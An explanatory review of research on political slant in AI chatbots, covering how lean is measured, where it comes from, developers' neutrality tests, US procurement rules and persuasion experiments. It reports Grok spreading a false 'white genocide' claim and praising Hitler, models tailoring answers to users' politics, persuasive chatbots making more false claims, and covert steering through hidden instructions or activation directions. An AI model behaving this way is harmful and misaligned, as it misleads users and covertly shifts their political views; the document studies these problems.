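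Chatbots therefore probably do lean left by default when users haven't revealed their politics, but a single sentence can reverse the lean. How easily this happens in normal use is less clear, because a model may treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly explains some of the shift. Few users introduce themselves so bluntly, so the effect in ordinary conversations is probably smaller than 28 to 62 points.

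### "Undocumented" or "illegal"

Users can also reveal their politics through the words they choose. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open models, which anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models, which users can reach only through the company.

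On a five-point scale, the loaded terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that uses them. Building a political assumption into the question, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services, made a difference of 1.14 points. The second figure is harder to interpret, because a model that agrees with most statements would appear to change sides whenever the statement's slant changed. But assumptions also had a strong effect when the models wrote free text, with no statement to agree with.

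Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of the user. In every model with enough data, the answers moved left when the user was described as liberal and right when the user was described as conservative. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than the user's race, sex, age or education. These results make it less likely that models accommodate only conservatives.

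Measurements of slant can also change when the prompt gives no hint about the user. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from 11 models using many different prompts. Their measures of political bias were often unstable, and the Political Compass exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. The models still generally leaned left, and those that had gone through post-training leaned further left.

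*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that much of this research has poor methods, but argues that the lean is convincing because so many papers find it. Their agreement proves little if they share a flaw, such as a kind of prompt that could skew dozens of quizzes in the same way. Ordinary readers, including many Democrats, also see the lean, which is stronger evidence because their judgement doesn't depend on how a quiz scores its answers.

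### What ChatGPT told voters before the midterms

Most of these tests sent questions through developer interfaces, where the model has no information about the user beyond the prompt. The ChatGPT app can also draw on the user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton researchers, tested how those conversations affected the app's political answers in the last four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

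They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension asked questions through each participant's account, such as which candidate to vote for if the cost of living matters most. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

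ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers subtracted the ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers with the same setting

The result was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers shifted by 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party.

A few answers changed far more than average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, and ChatGPT gave both with memory on. The slant usually came from what an answer emphasised, while its sources and tone hardly changed.

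The analysis is preliminary and relies on AI judges. Harrison quotes Hall as saying that AI can't yet accurately predict how users will perceive an answer. This limitation matters less here than in a test of overall slant, because the judges compared answers to the same question. Any tendency to rate every answer as slightly too far left or right mostly cancels out.

The direction of the shift suggests that memory moves answers toward each user's own party instead of moving them all the same way. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the average answer would stay the same, but the two groups would receive slightly different accounts of the same election. The answers could still lean one way overall. If answers without memory averaged −0.5, for example, a shift of 0.10 SD would give Democrats about −0.58 and Republicans about −0.42, both of which favour the Democratic side.

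## Where does the slant come from, and can an AI system be neutral?

A chatbot's default lean could come from the text it learned from, from post-training, or from instructions its owner wrote in the system prompt. The cause determines who can change the lean and how quickly. A company can rewrite those instructions in minutes, but it can't easily replace the writing on the internet.

### The text that models learn from

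Most companies keep their training data secret, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied three models with public data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled about 1.4 million documents and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the documents from the first stage of training were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In the post-training data for one of the models, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3 to 1.

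Because the models that did the sorting could have a slant of their own, Ceron and colleagues checked them against news articles rated by people. The models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than measured.

The researchers then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to 239 political statements. The average correlation was 0.88, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each correlation rests on only eight points. The datasets were also so similar that a model would probably have matched another model's training data almost as well as its own. To show that the text causes the lean, researchers would have to change the text and retrain the model.

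### Before and after post-training

A *base model* is a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, before post-training. Comparing it with the finished version should show what post-training adds, but the results conflict. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models tended to lean further right than post-trained ones. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models' policy recommendations already leaned left, though generally less than those of chatbots. In the one model that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage, the lean stayed in the same direction. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen the lean, but it is unclear whether the lean starts there.

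Base models are hard to test because they continue a text instead of answering a question. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to a small Meta Llama model. The base version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". After post-training, the model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and introduced abortion as a complex topic with arguments on both sides. Tam suggests other researchers may have created the left lean by forcing models to pick an answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary readers also saw a lean in answers models wrote freely.

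The clearest case of post-training creating a slant concerns countries rather than political parties. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven models invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and made them choose which side had acted more justifiably. They tested each model before and after post-training. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had learned mainly from Chinese text, yet it was roughly even before post-training. Afterwards, it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

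Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China. Chance alone would match at least six of seven models to their makers' side about 6% of the time. A base model may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. But the change in Qwen is too large to be due to chance.

### Reward models trained only on truth

Human raters are slow, so developers often train a *reward model* to score answers in their place. A political lean in the reward model can pass to the chatbot trained on its scores. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three reward models trained on human preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

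The raters' politics could explain that, so the researchers removed the raters' preferences from the process:

1. They collected four sets of true and false statements, covering school science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers, and obvious everyday facts.
2. They took out the few political items they could find.
3. They trained reward models of three sizes on each set to score true statements above false ones, which gave 12 combinations.
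4. They had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic.

Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further.

The breakdown by topic doesn't fit well with the idea that the models lean left because the left is correct more often. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions and leaned right on the death penalty, and neither lean follows from school science. On climate change, where the scientific consensus is strongest, the lean was less than a third as large as on unions.

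Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause. Differences in wording between true and false statements seemed to explain the lean for only one of the four sets. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. The reward models were also small by current standards. The experiment shows that a developer can produce a lean unintentionally, but it doesn't show that the answers a truth-trained model scores higher are truer.

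### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers who reduced racial bias in hiring decisions did so by removing a direction from a model's activations. Adding a direction can create a slant. If v is an activation and u is the direction that separates Republican from Democratic text, the new activation is

v′ = v + αu

A positive α pushes the model towards one party and a negative α towards the other. Tam found such a direction using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. In earlier work, pushing the post-trained Llama model along this direction could reverse its position on an issue, though the text sometimes shifted away from the intended party. Pushing along narrower directions, such as one linked to progressive advocacy, changed what the base model wrote but left the post-trained model's text balanced. Tam concludes that post-training had disconnected the partisan information from the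 output without erasing it.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to shift models' answers to the Political Compass test in several languages. A company could do this to its own product, and publishing the system prompt would not reveal it.

### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The claim that white South Africans face a genocide is false, but Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted it. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok around the clock.

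People noticed this change within hours because Grok raised the subject even in answers about other topics. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. When the company released Grok 4 that week, users found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI said that nobody had told it to do so and that the model had inferred it should agree with its maker. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

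A chatbot's owner can evidently shift its politics, but not always precisely. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its published instructions. It reported in September 2025 that the changes made up to 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-playing test of eight models, Grok was the only one that did not lean left.

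Instructions also work better on some models than on others. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts to tell models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing consultant. Most models barely changed, but two small versions of GPT-5 changed markedly. A few partisan example answers in the user's message had more effect, especially on newer and larger models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) had seven open models answer as invented people, and all seven moved in the intended direction when right-wing authoritarian views were added to those people's descriptions. If newer models do follow political cues more reliably, their owners are gaining control over slant.

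### Four ways to be neutral

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether immigration increases crime in the United States. Here are four policies that a developer could call neutral:

| Policy | Answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The chatbot declines to discuss the subject | The user learns nothing, and the developer still has to decide which questions are political |
| Present both sides | Some people say yes and others say no, for these reasons | A weak claim can look as well supported as a strong one |
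| Match public opinion | Probably yes | The majority can be wrong, and majorities differ between countries |
| Follow expert evidence | Probably no | Experts can be wrong or share a bias |

The third answer reflects a Pew survey from early 2024, in which 57% of Americans said the large number of migrants trying to enter the country led to more crime. The fourth reflects an estimate by the economist Ran Abramitzky and colleagues that immigrants are about 60% less likely to be in prison than people born in the United States.

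Now suppose the user asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. Evidence about crime is relevant, but it can't settle how much weight to give wages, national identity or the interests of people who want to move. Presenting both sides has an obvious advantage here over following experts, who have no special authority on those values. A developer that applied one policy to both questions would handle at least one of them badly.

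Santurkar, whose 2023 paper compared language models with opinion polls, argues in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* that models should match human opinion more closely, because they over-represent some groups and neglect others. Andrew Hall suggests in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure how slanted users find their models and adjust them. Both proposals let a developer measure neutrality without relying on its own idea of the centre. But a company that followed either one strictly would have a reason to soften correct answers that many people dislike.

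### Does agreeing with experts count as slant?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff argues that a left lean is the predictable result of good training. Developers train chatbots to be honest, which in science and medicine means following the best available evidence. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the far right more often. A model that gave false claims equal weight would look more neutral but be less honest. Developers also train chatbots to avoid harm and discrimination, and Hagendorff considers these aims closer to left-wing values. He thinks that researchers who call the lean a defect are undermining this training.

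The best reply accepts the point about honesty but argues that it explains only part of the lean. A chatbot that affirms human-caused climate change is reporting a finding, but recommending a carbon tax also requires weighing costs against benefits. Experts' politics can affect which questions they study and which harms they measure, particularly in the social sciences. A model can also slant an answer by choosing which true facts to mention. Deciding what counts as harm is a moral choice, and Hagendorff himself observes that developers leave out values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives than to liberals. If he is right, the lean results partly from what developers chose to reward.

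The evidence supports one important point in the reply, that the lean isn't inevitable. American readers rated Google's models as close to neutral, although Google trains them to be honest and harmless too. Developers can also reward conservative values alongside liberal ones. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained some models to respect traditional values and institutions as well as more progressive views, according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). But Hagendorff is right that a chatbot shouldn't move halfway towards a false claim just because one party believes it. A test that counts every correct but politically inconvenient answer as slant will reward models for being vague.

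### How developers score their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) identifies five kinds of political bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, five for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones.

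The overall score has no direction, so it can't show whether a model leans left. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) reported that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues. If the share were the same for ChatGPT, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. The Washington Post's test found a far higher share of one-sided answers, but it asked a later model divisive questions with a tight word limit, while OpenAI sampled ordinary use.

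Anthropic's test from November 2025 uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair approach a topic from opposite sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of each party's health-care policy. A model is *even-handed* if it helps equally well with both. If it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it scores badly. These were the results:

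| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, an apparent conflict of interest, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the answers they both graded for even-handedness. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The AI graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked. GPT-5 may also have been at a disadvantage when it was tested, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt containing instructions to be balanced and GPT-5 with no system prompt.

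Most of the test's prompts ask for help from a particular side's perspective. A model could therefore write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when a user asks an open question, so high scores on this test don't contradict the outside tests that found a left lean.

Anthropic's latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored 99% for even-handedness in the October 2026 report, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, the machine-run news site that published the piece, could not find how many pairs of mirrored prompts Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. It ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the new Claude models, and a grader from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. A test this small can't confirm the 99% figure, because a model that handled only 92% of pairs fairly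 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 36.

Developers have commercial and political reasons to publish such scores. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's emphasis on neutrality to the Trump administration's growing campaign against "woke AI".

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" sets two conditions for federal purchases of language models. A model must be truth-seeking, which means it puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, which means it is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can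 readily see them.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including details of post-training, system prompts and bias test results, but the guidance sets no pass mark for neutrality.

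This is milder than the order's title suggests, and there is a reasonable case for it. A government can insist on accurate products, and Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers showed why it might need to. Disclosure would also help agencies find hidden instructions like the one behind Grok's "white genocide" posts. But a rule about intentional judgements doesn't cover unintended slant, such as slant from the training text or a reward model. Trump's order against disparate-impact liability likewise made intent the test. The two conditions can also conflict. An accurate answer about immigrants and crime may look partisan, and the order doesn't specify which condition takes priority.

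Critics object that the order is itself ideological, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the government was using its buying power to push companies towards its own views, and that companies might stop correcting real racial and gender biases. Companies often sell versions of the same model to both agencies and the public, so a change made to win a federal contract could affect public users too. The order's defenders can answer that companies can still sell other versions elsewhere, but maintaining separate versions costs money.

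Other critics doubt that the government will apply the rule evenly. In August 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that Grok's record violated the order. The following month, the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. The agreement came before the guidance, so it is weak evidence of how officials apply the finished rules.

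## How far can a slanted AI system move opinions in an experiment?

A slanted chatbot can skew society only if it changes some of its users' minds. To measure this, researchers randomly assign people to different AI systems, ask for their political views afterwards and compare the groups. In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to argue for one side, an instruction that ordinary chatbots don't have. In a few, participants did not know about the instruction. Even fewer experiments tested a chatbot as its developer supplied it.

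For comparisons between studies, a shift of 0.1 on a 1-to-5 scale equals 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

### Chatbots with orders to persuade

In 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After three rounds of messages, support for the chatbot's candidate had risen by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than existing supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report a 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

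Most Americans already had firm views on Trump, which probably limited the effect. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points, and one on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. The researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

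*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a chatbot persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

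These are the approximate gains from changing one thing about the chatbot:

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

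Researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a chatbot that is as persuasive as a large company's product.

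The most persuasive chatbots made many checkable claims, but a smaller share of their claims was true than of those made by less persuasive chatbots. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot that combined every persuasive feature would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

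False claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on both studies: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Telling one model to make up information didn't significantly change how persuasive it was, although this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all the experiments, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A slanted chatbot could therefore persuade people using only true claims.

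### Compared with a campaign advertisement

Bailey and Torres's comparison with advertising relies on advertisements that other researchers had shown to other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested campaign videos and chatbots in the same experiment. They measured support for letting immigrants who are in the United States illegally qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the policy, or talked with a chatbot that argued for it. Compared with the unrelated video, the campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

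These figures look much larger than Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points partly because they count people who crossed into support. Someone near the middle can do that after a small change in opinion. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people than the campaign video did. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote about 600 words.

The two experiments in the paper covered 19,145 people and seven models. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The instruction to argue with facts didn't make every model more persuasive, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

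Chatbots can also compete with expert debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human competitors included four world debating champions.

### A hidden instruction

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A company that wanted to shift its users' politics would be unlikely to tell them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans use GPT-3.5 without telling them that it might be biased. For some participants, the software secretly added an instruction to each message, telling the model to respond, for example, as a radical left Democrat. For others the instruction was conservative, and for a control group it was neutral.

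Participants first learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version of the AI system had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right, compared with those who used the neutral version. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version multiplied those odds by about four in both parties.

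In a second task, participants acted as mayor, divided a budget, asked the model for feedback, and then revised their plan. Democrats who used the conservative version cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

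The neutral version also moved both parties' supporters to the left on the topics liberals usually support, and the liberal version moved them no further. The shift could be evidence of a default slant, but it could also come from learning what the proposals were. No group learned about them without a chatbot, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

The hidden instructions were far more extreme than the ordinary slant of any popular chatbot. Petrova (2025) reports in *Just a few chats with a biased AI* that the researchers also measured opinions only right after the conversation.

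### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Many email programs and word processors now suggest the next few words. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether biased suggestions change writers' opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier study by Jakesch in which people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it.

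The new research consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people. As Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the first one worked like this:

1. All 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education.
2. One group saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and could accept them by pressing the tab key.
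3. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and had no suggestions. A control group wrote without any help.
4. Everyone then answered questions about standardised tests, mixed with unrelated questions that hid the purpose of the study.

People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than the control group, equivalent to nearly 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. Reading a list of the arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. The roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also moved toward the AI's side. Their result is less reliable than the overall comparison because they weren't randomly assigned to that group, but it suggests that the AI's words can affect people who don't use them.

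The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they could track how each person's views changed. People again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not.

Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or have the AI's arguments fresher in their minds. The last explanation would suggest a short-lived effect, but nobody knows how long it lasts because the researchers measured it only in the short term.

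### Chatbots with no side to argue

Ordinary chatbots show a slant in tests even when nobody has told them to persuade anyone. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied 935 registered American voters before the 2024 election, 695 of whom discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anybody, but the models consistently presented Biden more favourably. Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About 24% of neutral participants moved towards him, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive.

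Potter and colleagues could not establish that the slant caused the shift. Among neutral voters, larger shifts were associated with more pro-Biden answers, but information about the candidates' policies could also have changed people's minds. The experiment still shows that a model may influence voters without being instructed to.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a more everyday use. They had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968 for courses on the history of ethnic minorities. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. One set of GPT-4o summaries had the model's default framing, and the researchers deliberately gave two others a liberal or conservative slant. Readers then answered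 questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate:

| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

People who read the default summaries ended up 0.10 points to the left of people who read Wikipedia, half the gap produced by the deliberately liberal summaries. Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, so the comparison can't show how far either source is from neutral.

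The result is also fragile. When the researchers analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical test found moderate evidence that there was no effect. In Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell calls the effects modest. He had thought the experiment might find nothing, and he suspects it would have found nothing if it had used famous events like the September 11 attacks, on which people already have firm opinions.

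The most direct test, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), had American voters discuss a policy issue with the same language models, with and without instructions to argue for one side. Models with these instructions moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. Without the instructions, the researchers detected no effect, and their margin of error ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. The average effect of 3.5 points across all conversations therefore came from the models instructed to persuade.

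This null result doesn't rule out every effect of default slant. A model may lean left on one issue and right on another. Potter and colleagues also studied a choice between two candidates, and their models strongly favored one. But Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about ordinary policy discussions because it isolates the effect of the instruction.

Here are the main results in points out of 100:

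| Experiment | What the AI had instructions to do | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Argue for a candidate | 2–3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argue for a position | 9.4 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggest text that favours one side | Nearly 12.5 |
| Shu and colleagues, liberal framing | Summarise history with a slant | About 5 |
| Shu and colleagues, default | Summarise history | 2.5 |
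| Aldahoul and colleagues, steered | Argue for one side | Over 10 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, unsteered | Discuss an issue | None detected |

In both studies that tested the two conditions, a liberal or one-sided instruction had a larger effect than the model's default. Comparisons between studies are less reliable, because the effect depends so much on the topic. For example, a chatbot that openly campaigned for Harris or Trump moved Americans about as far as GPT-4o's default summary of a strike that few had heard of. Hiding the instruction doesn't seem to weaken the effect much, since the autocomplete result is one of the largest in the table.

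### Why people may not notice

About three-quarters of the people who saw biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Slant can be hard to notice, partly because it can consist entirely of emphasis. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, the conservative model's answers emphasized security and protecting citizens, while the liberal model's emphasized fairness and support for vulnerable people. Neither model used standard persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, more often than the neutral model. A reader has to know something about the subject already to notice what such an answer leaves out, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't. In the opinion task, about 81% of participants' first questions were about what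 the topic was.

Users may also resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people did so because they saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

Noticing the slant may not protect people much from its influence. Around half of the people who used one of Fisher and colleagues' biased models recognised it as biased, and their opinions shifted just as far as those of the people who didn't. But the researchers asked about bias only afterwards, so this comparison can't show how far the same people's opinions would have shifted if they hadn't noticed.

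### When people hear that a chatbot is biased

A warning is a better test because researchers can randomly assign who receives it. In the second autocomplete experiment, researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

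A more political warning did make the AI less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed this belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

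Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop. Among people who had strongly held the belief, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

The warning may have reduced the chatbot's effect by more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people because they held a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounts for part of the 1.20-point drop, the chatbot's own effect was smaller than 1.20 points, and the warning removed a larger share of it.

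The two studies can both be right. A general message that AI can be biased was significantly less effective than one that linked ChatGPT to the opposing party, and the autocomplete warnings did not appeal to party loyalty. Unlike a suggested phrase, a conversation also lets people object.

Accusations that chatbots are "woke" or serve Trump's allies could therefore limit the influence that the accusers fear, but they would do so even when a chatbot is right. In this experiment, the warning helped people hold on to beliefs that most economists consider wrong.

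*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* instructed GPT-4 to make people either more or less sure of their opinions on issues such as housing and immigration, while a comparison group had a non-political conversation. Among the 1,968 participants, the political conversations reduced confidence for up to 21 days. The experiment found no evidence that they increased it, which casts doubt on the idea that chatbots harden everyone's existing views. People who are already confident have little room to become more so, which might explain part of the difference. The effect could also make people less certain without moving the public to the left or right.

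### From a survey to the public

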